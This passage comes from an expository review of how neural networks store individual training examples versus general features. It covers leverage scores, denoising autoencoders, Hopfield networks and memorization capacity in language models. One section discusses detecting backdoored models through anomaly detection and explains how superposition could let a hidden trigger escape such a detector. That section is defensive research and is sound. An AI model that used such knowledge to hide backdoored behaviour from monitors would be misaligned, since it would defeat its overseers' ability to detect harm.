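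The toy model should behave similarly. Suppose 3,000 of its 30,000 training examples are repeats. If each distinct example appears only twice, none displaces a feature. If each appears 50 times, there are 60 distinct examples, more than enough to displace all five features. If each appears 1,500 times, there are only two, which displace two features and leave three. This would explain a peak at intermediate repeat counts, but the paper offers a different analogy, based on linear regression. Nobody has checked whether repeated documents displace features in the language models.

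### Olah's measure of stored examples

Counting copies shows which examples a network is likely to have memorized. Olah wanted to find them from the network's activations. Superposition is usually hard to study in real networks because nobody knows what the features are, but researchers do know what the training examples are. In a comment published with the paper by Henighan and colleagues, he proposed a measure called maximal data dimensionality:

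D*ᵢ = max over v of (v·hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v·hⱼ)²

For each direction v in the hidden space, the fraction is example i's share of the total squared activation along that direction. D* is the example's largest share along any direction, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The original dimensionality uses only the direction of the example's own hidden vector. That works for a polygon, but in a real network a memorized example probably also activates some common features. Suppose 99 examples have the hidden vector (1, 0) and one has (1, 1). The odd example has a dimensionality of only 0.04, because its hidden vector points partly along the direction that all the others share. But it is the only one with any activation along (0, 1), so its D* is 1.

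There is a formula for the maximum. Let M = Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, so that the denominator is vᵀMv, and suppose that M has an inverse. Substituting u = M^½v turns the fraction into

(u · M^−½hᵢ)² / ‖u‖²

This is the squared length of the part of M^−½hᵢ that lies along u. It is largest when u points in the same direction as M^−½hᵢ, and it then equals the full squared length of that vector:

D*ᵢ = hᵢᵀM⁻¹hᵢ

If no example has any activation in some direction, M has no inverse, so the pseudo-inverse M⁺, which leaves out such directions, takes its place.

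Statisticians call this quantity the leverage score. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) lists the same maximum among its standard properties, and *A Tight Superlinear Lower Bound on the Sketching Dimension* (2026) gives the form with the pseudo-inverse. The scores of all the examples add up to the trace of M⁺M, which is the rank of M, or the number of independent directions the activations occupy. The rank normally equals the number of live neurons (those that activate on at least one example), but it can be lower if some neurons' activations are exact combinations of others'.

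The formula also makes D* much easier to compute. Hobbhahn searched for the best v by gradient-based optimization, which took about five hours for 50,000 images at first and about a minute after he optimized the code. He warns that stopping the search too early produces curves that look meaningful but are wrong, and he recommends checking that the scores add up to the number of live neurons. For a network with 512 hidden neurons, the formula replaces the search with a single pseudo-inverse of a 512-by-512 matrix.

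In linear regression, an example's leverage measures how far its fitted value moves when its recorded output changes by one unit. If the leverage is 1, the fit passes exactly through that example whatever its recorded output. D* therefore measures how freely a linear output layer, fitted by least squares to fixed hidden vectors, could fit one example independently of the others. But D* depends only on the hidden vectors, not on the labels or the output weights, so it can't show whether the network does fit the example that way.

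Statisticians have long used leverage to find outliers, as *Efficient Data-Driven Leverage Score Sampling Algorithm for the Minimum Volume Covering Ellipsoid* (2024) points out. Olah noticed that if one fits a Gaussian centred on zero to the hidden vectors, the negative log-likelihood of example i is a constant plus T·D*ᵢ/2. A high score means the example's activations are improbable given those of the other examples.

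The measure can miss repeated examples, which are the ones Jermyn studied. If an example appears R times, its copies have equal activation along every direction, so each copy's D* is at most 1/R. In a dataset of 60,000 images and a network with 512 live neurons, the average D* is 512/60,000, or about 0.009. Each copy of an image that appeared 256 times could score at most 0.004, below the average, even if the network had stored the image perfectly. Adding up the scores of identical copies fixes this, but near-duplicates would be harder to handle.

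### Results on handwritten digits

Olah tried D* on a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image dataset. He first rescaled every image to the same length, because otherwise digits drawn with thick strokes look like exceptions. Most training images had similar scores, with a few outliers at both ends. The highest scores, almost 100 times those of typical images, belonged to strange-looking digits. If typical scores were close to the average of 0.009, each of these images had nearly a whole direction to itself. Olah called the result far from conclusive but found it tempting to believe that the network had memorized these images as special cases.

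Hobbhahn replicated the result with 50,000 MNIST images and published a longer set of checks in *More findings on maximal data dimension*. He first applied D* to the toy model, predicting that the scores would be high and nearly equal while the model memorized, and lower and more uneven once it represented features. The plots matched, which he considered mild evidence for the measure. But with two hidden dimensions the scores always add up to 2, so their average is 2/T and must fall as the dataset grows, whatever the model has learned. Only the change from nearly equal to uneven scores is evidence that D* detects the switch from memorizing to representing features.

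Networks that differed only in their random seed ranked the MNIST images similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87. Images of the digit 1 tended to score lower than images of 0, as one would expect if people write 1s more uniformly.

Other checks went against Hobbhahn's expectations. He expected stronger weight decay to discourage memorization and make the scores more equal, but it had almost no effect. He also expected misclassified images to have low scores, on the theory that the network had failed to learn them. After full training, they were spread evenly over the range of scores, and earlier in training they were more common among high-scoring images. This is less surprising if D* measures how unusual an image is, because a partly trained network is likely to make more mistakes on unusual images.

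The strongest evidence against the test is that the curve of scores hardly changed between random initialization and the end of training. The random network also ranked the images in nearly the same order as the trained one. A network with random weights has not memorized anything, so its high scores can come only from the images, because an unusual image usually still has an unusual hidden vector after passing through random weights. The high scores in the trained network are therefore not evidence of memorization, however unusual the images look. Agreement between random seeds is weak evidence too, since networks can give the same images high scores without having learned anything.

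The trained network may still have memorized those images. A random hidden layer already gives a strange digit a direction that few other images share, and training could use that direction to label the digit correctly without changing the hidden layer much. D* would then identify examples that are easy to memorize, whether or not the network has memorized them.

Comparing the scores of training images with those of images the network had never seen could separate these possibilities. One commenter asked to see the scores of such unseen images. If researchers compute D* over both groups together, the groups should have the same distribution of scores before training, because the split was random. Any difference that appears after training must come from training. Neither Olah nor Hobbhahn reported this test. Measuring counterfactual memorization would be more direct, but it takes much more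 training.

### Detecting hidden special cases

Olah was interested in D* partly because of mechanistic anomaly detection, or noticing when a model reaches its output for a different reason than usual. This could help find a backdoor, a harmful response that a model gives only to a rare trigger. Olah described his MNIST experiment as a possible example of this, but warned that superposition could make the general problem harder than it seems.

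Jermyn's model with one repeated example illustrates the difficulty. It has four ordinary features and one special case that rarely activates, all sharing two neurons. As in the ordinary pentagon, the two features on either side of the special case can together produce a hidden vector that points towards its corner. Distinguishing the special case from an unusual mixture of ordinary features requires knowing how the directions are arranged. Olah noted that this isn't too hard in two dimensions, where one can look at a plot, but in a large model a harmful direction could lie among many harmless ones. He guessed that anomaly detection is not much easier than understanding the whole network, though he called this guess very uncertain.

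Another researcher replied that detection might not require decoding superposition. A detector has to flag that something atypical has happened, but it needn't identify the feature involved or its direction. He described searching for an explanation of the model's activity on inputs where it is known to behave well. A new input counts as anomalous if some such explanation fails to account for the model's activity on it. Ordinary training already finds weights that can read superposed features without anyone listing them, so training might find suitable explanations too. He conceded that this argument doesn't quite work as it stands, and that it's unclear what properties such explanations need.

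Olah expected any successful method to amount to solving superposition. He argued that if a method can detect when a particular feature is active, recovering the full set of directions becomes easy. But this applies only if the method identifies individual features, which the other researcher thought unnecessary.

D* offers some support for both positions. By a rough calculation, each copy of the repeated example in Jermyn's model would score about 0.1, and a typical example containing one of the four features would score about 0.01. D* could therefore pick out the special case without knowing the features. But it succeeds because the stored example has unusually strong activations. In a larger model with many features in superposition, ordinary inputs would produce plenty of activation along almost every direction, including that of a hidden special case, so an input that triggered the special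 case at ordinary strength would get an ordinary score.

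## Other networks that store examples when data are few and features when data are many

Several other networks go from storing individual examples to storing what the examples share. Some are simple enough to analyse mathematically, and others are closer to practical use. They support much of the toy model's account, but none clearly shows examples stored in superposition.

In 2018, years before the toy model, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained large autoencoders on small datasets and then fed each output back in as the next input. The outputs converged to training examples. The examples had become attractors, states that a repeated process returns to after a small disturbance. A network trained only to copy its inputs can therefore store individual training examples.

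### A denoising autoencoder with proofs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, worked out what the stored examples can look like in the weights. They studied a denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover a clean example from a noisy copy. For an input x, it computes

x' = W₂ ReLU(W₁ᵀx)

Each hidden neuron has one column in W₁ and one in W₂. Its activation is the dot product of the input and its column of W₁, or zero if the dot product is negative. The output is the sum of the columns of W₂, weighted by these activations. During training, random noise of standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input, and the loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Unlike the toy model, this network has no biases, and its ReLU acts on the hidden neurons instead of the output.

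The proofs assume that the training data form well-separated clusters. Each example must be within a fraction α of its cluster mean, relative to the mean's length. The cosine between any two cluster means must be at most β, which is negative, so the means are more than 90 degrees apart. An input from one cluster then overlaps negatively with the neurons of every other cluster, and the ReLU switches those neurons off. If the noise is too weak to switch them back on, the network acts as a separate linear network on each cluster, and the best weights for a linear network have a known formula.

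Suppose every cluster is a single example and the network has at least as many neurons as examples. One solution then gives neuron i the weights rᵢXᵢ in both layers, where Xᵢ is training example i and

rᵢ² = (‖Xᵢ‖² − λT) / (‖Xᵢ‖⁴ + σ²‖Xᵢ‖²)

Any spare neurons have zero weights. Each column is a scaled copy of a training example, so plotting the weights would show the training set. For examples of unit length with σ = 0.2 and no weight decay, rᵢ² is about 0.96, and the network returns each example at about 96% of its strength on average.

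The solution looks different when each cluster contains many examples and the network has far fewer neurons than examples. Each cluster then gets a block of neurons, which covers the directions in which the cluster's examples are largest on average. Without weight decay, the network multiplies the part of the input along each of these directions by

s / (s + σ²)

where s is the average squared size of the cluster's examples in that direction. With σ = 0.2, a direction with s = 1 keeps 96% of its strength, and a direction with s = 0.04, where the noise is as strong as the signal, keeps 50%. With enough examples, these weights depend on the statistics of the cluster and hardly at all on which examples happened to be in the training set. The network can therefore denoise new inputs from the same clusters.

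Real image datasets often contain many copies of some images. Zhang and colleagues treat the copies of one image as their own cluster and prove that the same network can then contain both kinds of weights, with one neuron for each duplicated image and a block for each well-sampled cluster. This resembles Jermyn's toy models, in which a repeated example took over one corner of the pentagon.

The formula also implies a similar threshold. For an image x that appears R times, it requires

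R‖x‖² > λT

so the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, as in Jermyn's rule. The reasons differ, however. In Jermyn's models the repeated example had to be worth more than a feature, while here it only has to be worth the penalty on its weights.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that when the noise is weak, there are local minima (points where no small change to the weights lowers the loss) close to the weights described above. They don't show that training finds these minima or that no other solution has a lower loss. Sharing an example between two neurons can give exactly the same output and penalty as storing it in one. In the experiments, three common optimizers all found the version with one neuron per example.

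The theorems also can't show which solution training produces when both are available, because no dataset meets the conditions for both. The memorizing solution needs every pair of training examples to be more than 90 degrees apart, but two examples in the same tight cluster are less than 90 degrees apart. In the toy model, the same training set allowed both kinds of solution, and the question was which one training would produce.

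The condition on angles also limits how many examples the memorizing theorem can cover. In n dimensions, at most n + 1 vectors can all be more than 90 degrees apart, so the theorem never covers more than n + 1 examples. It doesn't cover the toy data, because vectors without negative values are never more than 90 degrees apart. Networks still seem to memorize in a weaker form when the condition fails. Networks trained on a few overlapping images approximately learned a set of perpendicular directions that together span the images, rather than the images themselves.

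Zhang and colleagues checked the theorems on photographs of faces. With five photographs, the columns of weights looked like the photographs themselves, while with 10,000 the columns captured statistics of the whole set. They also trained networks at a range of noise levels and combined them to generate images. The combined networks reproduced training photographs when the training set was small and produced new faces when it was large.

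The two cases differed in more than dataset size. The researchers chose the five photographs for their clear separation, and they trained the large-data network for 80 times as many steps with a hundredth of the weight decay. They report that small changes to the training settings don't alter the pattern, so these differences probably don't explain all of it. But with only two dataset sizes, the comparison can't show where the network switches from storing examples to storing features, or whether test loss peaks between the two sizes.

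The memorizing denoising autoencoder also fails differently from the toy model. Given a new face, it returned a clear picture resembling a training photograph, which gave a high test loss. The ideal memorizing toy model returns almost nothing for a new input because its biases remove partial matches. The autoencoder has no biases, so any positive overlap with a stored photograph affects its output.

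### One neuron per example

The memorizing solution is close to the lookup table that Henighan and colleagues considered too wasteful for a language model. The memorizing solution needs at least as many neurons as examples, while the toy model can arrange many examples around a polygon with only two neurons.

This limit holds for any choice of weights, not just the solution in the theorem. Every output of the denoising autoencoder is a weighted sum of the columns of W₂, so the outputs of a network with 100 neurons lie in a space of at most 100 dimensions. A thousand perpendicular images span a thousand dimensions, so the network can't reproduce them all. The toy model avoids the limit because its biases and ReLU act after the multiplication by Wᵀ and can remove the interference between examples.

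The theorems therefore support the claim that networks store individual examples when data are scarce, but not that they store them in superposition, because this network can't do that.

### Concentrated activations in diffusion models

In the denoising autoencoder, a memorized example strongly activates one neuron, while an example from a well-sampled cluster activates a whole block of neurons more evenly. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same difference in three diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text. They added a little noise to each generated image, passed it through the model without a text prompt and calculated the standard deviation of the activations in one intermediate layer, which is high when a few activations are very large and many are small.

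Activations were concentrated on a few neurons for memorized images and spread more evenly for others. For Stable Diffusion, a threshold on the standard deviation of the activations detected 96% of 500 memorized images and wrongly flagged 1% of 500 others. At the same false-positive rate, it detected 91% for a model trained on part of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 98% for a model trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. An earlier method that also works without the prompt detected about 92%, 53% and 1% for the three models, respectively.

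These figures probably overstate how well the method would do on an unsorted collection of images. For the ImageNet and CIFAR10 models, the researchers counted an image as memorized if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9, and compared these images with ones that scored below 0.5, which left out the ambiguous cases in between.

The memorized images might also be unusual in themselves, like the digits that scored highly in Hobbhahn's untrained network. Running the same images through a diffusion model that was not trained on them would show how much of the concentration comes from memorization.

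Other measurements don't rely on the size of the activations. Near a memorized image, small changes to the input affected the output in only a few directions, dominated by the memorized image. Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the style of generated images by adding the average activations of images in the desired style. Ordinary images changed smoothly as the researchers added more of this average, whereas memorized images changed abruptly past a threshold. Both results fit a model that stores memorized images as special cases.

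None of this is good evidence for superposition. Concentrated activations fit better with the idea that some neurons are reserved for particular images, whereas examples on a polygon share both neurons of the toy model. But the network could still store many images using different combinations of a few neurons. Measuring how often different memorized images strongly activate the same neurons would help distinguish these possibilities.

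### Hopfield networks that learn features from stored patterns

Physicists have found a similar change in the Hopfield network, a much older model of memory. Each unit has the value +1 or −1, and a pattern is one setting of all the units. A fixed rule, not gradient descent, determines the weights. Up to a constant factor, the weight between two units is the product of their values, summed over the stored patterns. It is positive if the two units usually agree and negative if they usually differ.

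To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version and repeatedly sets each unit to the sign of the weighted sum of the other units. If it settles back into the pattern, the pattern is an attractor. A large network can store about 0.138 random patterns per unit, or about 138 patterns with 1,000 units, and storing more than that makes it suddenly lose all of them.

Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2026), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, which they first released in 2023, replaced the random patterns with mixtures of hidden features. Each feature fₖ is a fixed random list of +1s and −1s, and each pattern is

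sign(Σₖ cₖfₖ)

with new random coefficients cₖ for every pattern. The network receives the patterns but never the features.

In a network with 1,000 units and 30 features, the patterns are attractors when there are few of them, although the limit is below 138 because patterns made from the same features are correlated. Above that limit, the patterns are no longer attractors, and the network's attractors resemble neither patterns nor features. Past a second threshold in the number of patterns, the features become attractors. If the network starts at a feature, the overlap between that feature and the state where the network settles jumps from zero to a substantial value at this threshold.

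The features emerge because the weights are sums over patterns. A feature with the same value at two units pushes them towards agreement in every pattern, since a negative coefficient reverses its effect on both. The combined effects of two different features cancel on average because their coefficients vary independently. As the number of patterns grows, the weights therefore approach those of a network that stored the features directly, up to a constant factor. The usual limit then applies to the features, so a network with 1,000 units can learn them only if there are fewer than about 138, however many patterns it receives.

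Negri and colleagues calculated the thresholds with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Their simulations agreed well with the calculations.

A sequel, *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues, 2024), added still more patterns. In simulations with 32,000 units, each pattern mixed a small number of features. After the features had become attractors, the stored patterns became stable again. Around the same point, new mixtures of the same features also became stable.

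A known flaw of Hopfield networks explains this recovery. A network that stores several patterns usually also has stable states that are mixtures of them. These "spurious states" are normally a nuisance because they match no stored pattern. Once the network has effectively stored features, however, a mixture of features is a valid pattern. The network then recognizes new patterns the same way it recognizes old ones, whereas with little data it stored only the patterns it was given. Patterns that mix more features need more data to become stable.

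"Recognizes" here means only that the network stayed close to a pattern when it started there. When it started from a random state, it usually settled into a state unrelated to the features.

### How the transition compares with the toy model's

Both models store examples when data are few and features when data are many, with no obvious structure in between. In the Hopfield network, recall of the stored patterns also gets worse and then better as data are added. This resembles double descent, except that it concerns recall instead of test loss.

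The middle range has different causes in the two models. Anthropic's reanalysis attributed the toy model's confused middle regime to failed optimization. In a Hopfield network, a formula sets the weights, so optimization can't fail. The network still loses its examples at one threshold and gains features at another. Poor training is therefore a plausible explanation for such a gap, but not the only one.

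In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) also found a gap in a simpler model. The model measures how the coordinates of T training examples vary together and generates random samples with the same variation. The data have n dimensions and equal variance in every direction except one, which has extra variance β and represents a feature.

With a single example and no regularization, every generated sample is a multiple of that example. As T grows, the typical cosine between a sample and the most similar training example falls as

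√(2 log T / T)

provided that n is much larger than T. It is about 0.30 with 100 examples and 0.12 with 1,000. The special direction becomes detectable only at T = n/β², where it emerges abruptly. With 10,000 dimensions and β = 1, this takes 10,000 examples, long after memorization has faded.

Maillard and Goldt also compared models trained on separate datasets. Once T was well above n, the models produced nearly the same outputs from the same random input, whether or not they had found the special direction. Other researchers had used such agreement between diffusion models as a sign of generalization. Here, it shows that the models have learned the overall spread of the data, but not necessarily its most important feature.

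The Hopfield result, like the denoising theorems, is not evidence for superposition, because the network stores fewer separate items than it has dimensions. With 1,000 units, it can store at most about 138 patterns individually. Once it has learned the features, many more patterns can be stable, but only as mixtures of at most about 138 features. Later versions of the Hopfield network, which let more than two units interact at a time, can store far more patterns than they have units. Negri and colleagues suggest extending their analysis to these versions, which would make a better comparison with the toy model.

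### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

Many tasks require both learning a rule and memorizing exceptions. English speakers form most past tenses by a rule but have to memorize that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) made a simple mathematical version of this problem in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each input is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A fixed linear rule determines most of the labels, and the rest are random "facts". The learner doesn't know which are which. It should apply the rule to new inputs and return the recorded label when it sees a fact again.

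The learner fits the facts the same way it fits wrong labels, and only the researchers' judgment of the result differs. Someone interested only in performance on new inputs would increase regularization to stop the learner from fitting random labels, but this would also erase the facts.

A linear classifier can't do both tasks well, because weights that follow the rule closely give no information about the random labels. Farné and colleagues compared it with kernel regression, which makes predictions from the similarity between a new input and every training input. For their calculations, the similarity can take the form

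K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is 1 if the two inputs are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The constants μ₁ and μ⋆ depend on the kind of network that the kernel represents.

The first term works like a linear classifier and can learn the rule. The second lets the learner store facts. In 1,000 dimensions, two random inputs typically have a ρ of about 0.03, so ρ² is about 0.001. The second term is therefore almost zero unless a training input reappears, and the learner can use it to correct the answer for one input with little effect on others. The toy model relies on a similar property to store examples, since each one responds only to a close match.

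In one case, 10% of the labels were facts and there were about 2.2 examples per input dimension. No method could get the error on new inputs below 20.1%. With the squared-error loss and regularization chosen to minimize that error, the linear classifier and two kernels all reached 20.8%. But only the kernel corresponding to a very wide ReLU network could recall the facts almost perfectly while predicting new inputs well. Its second constant, μ⋆², is 36% as large as μ₁², compared with 9% for the other kernel, which corresponds to a network with a smooth S-shaped activation.

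Farné and colleagues also built a version of the task from CIFAR10 photographs. The trade-off between rule and facts persisted with fixed kernels but was much smaller in deeper networks that learned their own representations. The theory doesn't explain how training produces such representations. It also doesn't test superposition, because kernel regression has a separate coefficient for every training example.

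### Rules and memorized labels in the same neurons

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, looked inside trained networks for a rule and its exceptions. They used the same addition task as Huang, Hu and colleagues, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained the networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums and replaced a share of the training answers with random wrong ones. Accuracy on new sums showed double descent as the networks grew, and stronger weight decay moved the dip to larger networks.

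When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the networks appeared not to have learned addition. Liu and Lu suspected that memorized answers were hiding the rule. Each hidden neuron has three lists of weights, which cover every possible first number, second number and answer. In networks trained on correct sums, each list forms a wave across the numbers from 0 to 112. Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each neuron's answer weights and deleted all other frequencies from its three lists.

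The filtered network got almost all new sums right. The deleted part of the weights, run as its own network, still reproduced many of the wrong training answers but did poorly on new sums. The original network had therefore learned addition, but its memorized answers masked the rule in its output.

In another test that supports this, Liu and Lu replaced the ReLU after training with its mirror image, which passes negative values and blocks positive ones. Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, while the network recalled fewer of the wrong answers it had memorized. The memorized answers depended more on the exact form of the activation than the rule did.

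To separate the rule from the exceptions, Liu and Lu ranked neurons by importance and kept the set that did best on held-out sums. This improved accuracy somewhat, but far less than filtering the whole network, because the rule was spread over many neurons that also helped to store exceptions. Filtering could separate the two only because the researchers knew that addition produces waves, and such knowledge isn't available for most tasks.

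This result is the closest of these to superposition, because the same neurons carry both a general rule and memorized exceptions. At 80% noise, there were about 5,100 wrong answers, while the standard experiments used at most 4,097 neurons. A network of that size that fitted all the wrong answers therefore could not have used a simple lookup table with one neuron for each.

A network can store more labels than it has neurons without giving each example its own direction. A single unit with 1,000 inputs can fit about 2,000 random yes-or-no labels, a classical result that Farné and colleagues recover as a special case. The unit has one output and no hidden layer in which to represent the examples. The toy model has to reproduce whole inputs, which takes much more information than a label. In Liu and Lu's networks, memorized answers and a general rule can share neurons, but it remains unknown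 whether each memorized answer has its own data-point feature.

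## Memorization capacity and double descent in language models

The researchers who built the toy datasets knew which patterns could recur in new examples, but nobody knows the process that generates text. A famous sentence can be both a memorized string and a real regularity of the language. Any measurement of memorization in a language model therefore depends on the definition chosen.

### What counts as memorized text

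Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, raised this problem in response to Olah's remark that language models should memorize texts such as the Bible. Nanda would describe this as learning a feature. Many documents quote the same verse, so a new document has a real chance of containing it, and a model that has learned the verse will predict new text better. Models also learn which pairs and triples of words tend to occur together, and he sees a verse as a longer case of the same thing. He would reserve "memorization" for ways in which the training set differs from the distribution it came from, such as a string that occurs once in training and would almost never occur again.

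Olah replied that he uses the word neutrally, to mean word-for-word recitation. He imagines a feature that responds only to one exact run of tokens, like the passage detectors described earlier. He considers this quite different from an ordinary feature, which responds to many different inputs, however common the verse is. He agreed that the verse is a property of the data, but added that the spam websites repeat to attract search engines is too, and one might think of memorizing that as overfitting.

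A common test for memorization in Olah's sense is to give a model the opening of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, applied this test to models with 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. Recall rose roughly with the logarithm of both the model size and the number of copies of a passage in the training data. Passages with more complex structure were harder to recall when they had fewer than ten copies, but the difference almost disappeared with hundreds of copies.

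A recall test can overstate or understate what a model has memorized. A model that can do arithmetic will correctly complete a sum it has never seen, and a model can fail to recall a passage that its weights still contain. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) tested saved copies of two models from different points in training. The models recalled some passages badly at one point and almost perfectly later, although they had apparently not seen them again in between. Adding random noise to the weights could also make passages recallable again. However, the researchers looked for repeats by searching for shared runs of at least 30 tokens, which can miss near copies. One passage they print is an automatic message from a chat channel's help bot, so the model may have seen many versions of it.

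Counterfactual memorization, which came up earlier in the argument about the toy model, avoids the first of these problems. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

where accuracy is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. They trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters for each of three datasets. Each model received a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. An announcement written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, which means that seeing it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A report on stock options that followed a standard template scored 0.04, because models could learn the template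 from other reports. The hardest texts also scored low, since even the models trained on them could not learn them.

By this definition a Bible verse is barely memorized, because removing one document leaves all the other copies. Among about 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. In recall tests, measured memorization instead rises with the number of duplicates.

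Another participant in the discussion with Nanda and Olah found the low scores unsatisfying, since a model that has learned a thousand slightly different copies has surely memorized something. The test could instead leave out every document that contains the verse. But if it went further and left out every document about frogs, it would measure generalization. He suggested treating memorization and generalization as ends of a scale, where a model has memorized a text if a very simple rule, such as a search for one phrase, picks out the documents whose removal destroys the model's performance on that text.

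### Measuring memorization in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorization through compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, a standard coding method can store the text in about −log₂ p bits with the model's help. Likely texts therefore take few bits. Let p(x) be the probability that the trained model gives to text x, and p_ref(x) the probability from a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. Their estimate of "unintended memorization" is

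max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ p_ref(x))

If a text takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 20 with the trained one, the trained model has memorized 80 bits of it. Producing a correct sum does not count as memorization if the reference model can also work it out. Morris and colleagues note that counterfactual memorization is a related measure whose reference is a model that never saw the text.

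Under this definition, a widely quoted verse counts as general knowledge if the reference model can recite it, and as memorization if it can't. The definition makes Nanda's question precise, but the answer depends on which reference model the researcher chooses.

### A capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 8 layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens. They drew every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits of information and each sequence carries 704. Because no sequence helps a model predict another, any performance better than a 1 in 2,048 guess comes from memorization rather than generalization.

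Each model memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorized bits levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest total as the model's capacity. In a separate check, they kept the number of sequences at 4,096 and varied their length, using a model with roughly 670,000 parameters:

| Tokens per sequence | Bits in the data | Bits memorized |
|---|---|---|
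| 8 | 0.36 million | 0.35 million |
| 32 | 1.44 million | 1.44 million |
| 64 | 2.88 million | 2.29 million |
| 128 | 5.77 million | 2.36 million |
| 256 | 11.5 million | 2.44 million |

Total memorization stops at about 3.5 bits per parameter. A straight line fitted to the capacities of all the models gave 3.64. At 16-bit precision, individual model shapes ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, averaging 3.51. Using 32-bit precision raised the average to only 3.83, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for storage.

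At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters could hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, while its 16-bit weights take up 2 gigabytes. This capacity is enough for about 5 million of the random sequences. Ordinary text takes fewer bits because much of it is predictable. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) report a typical loss equivalent to about 2.9 bits per token for an 800-million-parameter model. At that rate, 3.6 billion bits would hold about 1.2 billion tokens word for word. The smaller Hubble models, which have about one billion parameters, trained on at least 100 billion tokens, so they could have memorized at most about 1% of their data. This estimate assumes that the capacity figure holds for a model 50 times larger than any that Morris and colleagues used to measure it.

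### How firm the capacity figure is

Morris and colleagues treat their measurements as lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most. They gave every model the same number of training steps, so a model saw each sequence less often when the dataset was larger. One model stored about 3.6 million bits of most datasets, but only 2.0 million when there were 8 million sequences. By a simple calculation, it had seen each of those sequences about 250 times.

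Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that limited training and tuning made earlier capacity estimates misleading. They used random facts that link a subject and a relation to an object, in the form of "Paris, capital of, France", and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact. Each model could see each fact up to 40,000 times. For N facts, the necessary width was close to

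2.76 ln(N + 81) − 10.1

so doubling a large set of facts added only about two dimensions. For 49,920 facts, a width of 19 was enough, which takes only 4,617 parameters outside the vocabulary table.

Counting the vocabulary table changes this result, because the table holds one vector for every entity and the number of entities grew with the number of facts. At 49,920 facts, the table contained 99% of the parameters. With all parameters counted, Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. Their result therefore doesn't overturn the rule that total capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Their figure is lower than 3.6, perhaps partly because they required perfect recall of every fact, while Morris and colleagues also counted partly memorized sequences.

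Their objection about training has better support. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the table had to grow roughly as N^1.5, much faster than with full tuning. They also cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after 100 times. Song and Ye, who followed the method of Morris and colleagues, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers that learned random answers. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter describes one kind of model, task and training, and other setups have given values from about 0.8 to 4.

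### The peak in test loss on real text

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text, again in sequences of 64 tokens. They removed duplicates a second time, because cutting documents into such short pieces makes 1–2% of the pieces identical. Total memorization rose with the size of the dataset until it came close to the capacity measured on random text. Beyond that point, the model memorized fewer bits of each sequence as the dataset grew.

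When they used a larger model as the reference, the total rose and then fell. They interpret the fall as the model replacing details of individual texts with patterns that apply to many. But part of the fall may come from the choice of reference. Suppose the small model normally needs 5 bits per token and the reference needs 3. If the small model has learned enough about one training text to need only 4, it still does worse than the reference, so the formula counts no memorized bits for that text.

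Test loss peaked where the information in the dataset began to exceed the model's capacity, at around 100,000 sequences, depending on model size. If a sequence carries 4 bits per token, 100,000 sequences carry about 26 million bits, which would fill a model with roughly 7 million parameters. The peak is consistent with the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues that test error is highest when a model can only just fit its training data, although here the size of the dataset is measured in bits instead of examples.

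Morris and colleagues offer one theory of the improvement beyond the peak. Once a model can't store texts individually, it has to save space by sharing information between them, and shared information also helps with new texts. This can't be the whole explanation of the peak, because test loss in their experiments also peaked on random sequences, which have nothing to share, at the same ratio of data to capacity. A model does best on an unseen random token by giving all 2,048 possibilities the same probability. If its loss is higher than that would produce, it is making confident wrong guesses, and the loss later falls only because it stops making them. On real text, the loss also falls because the model learns information that helps with new texts.

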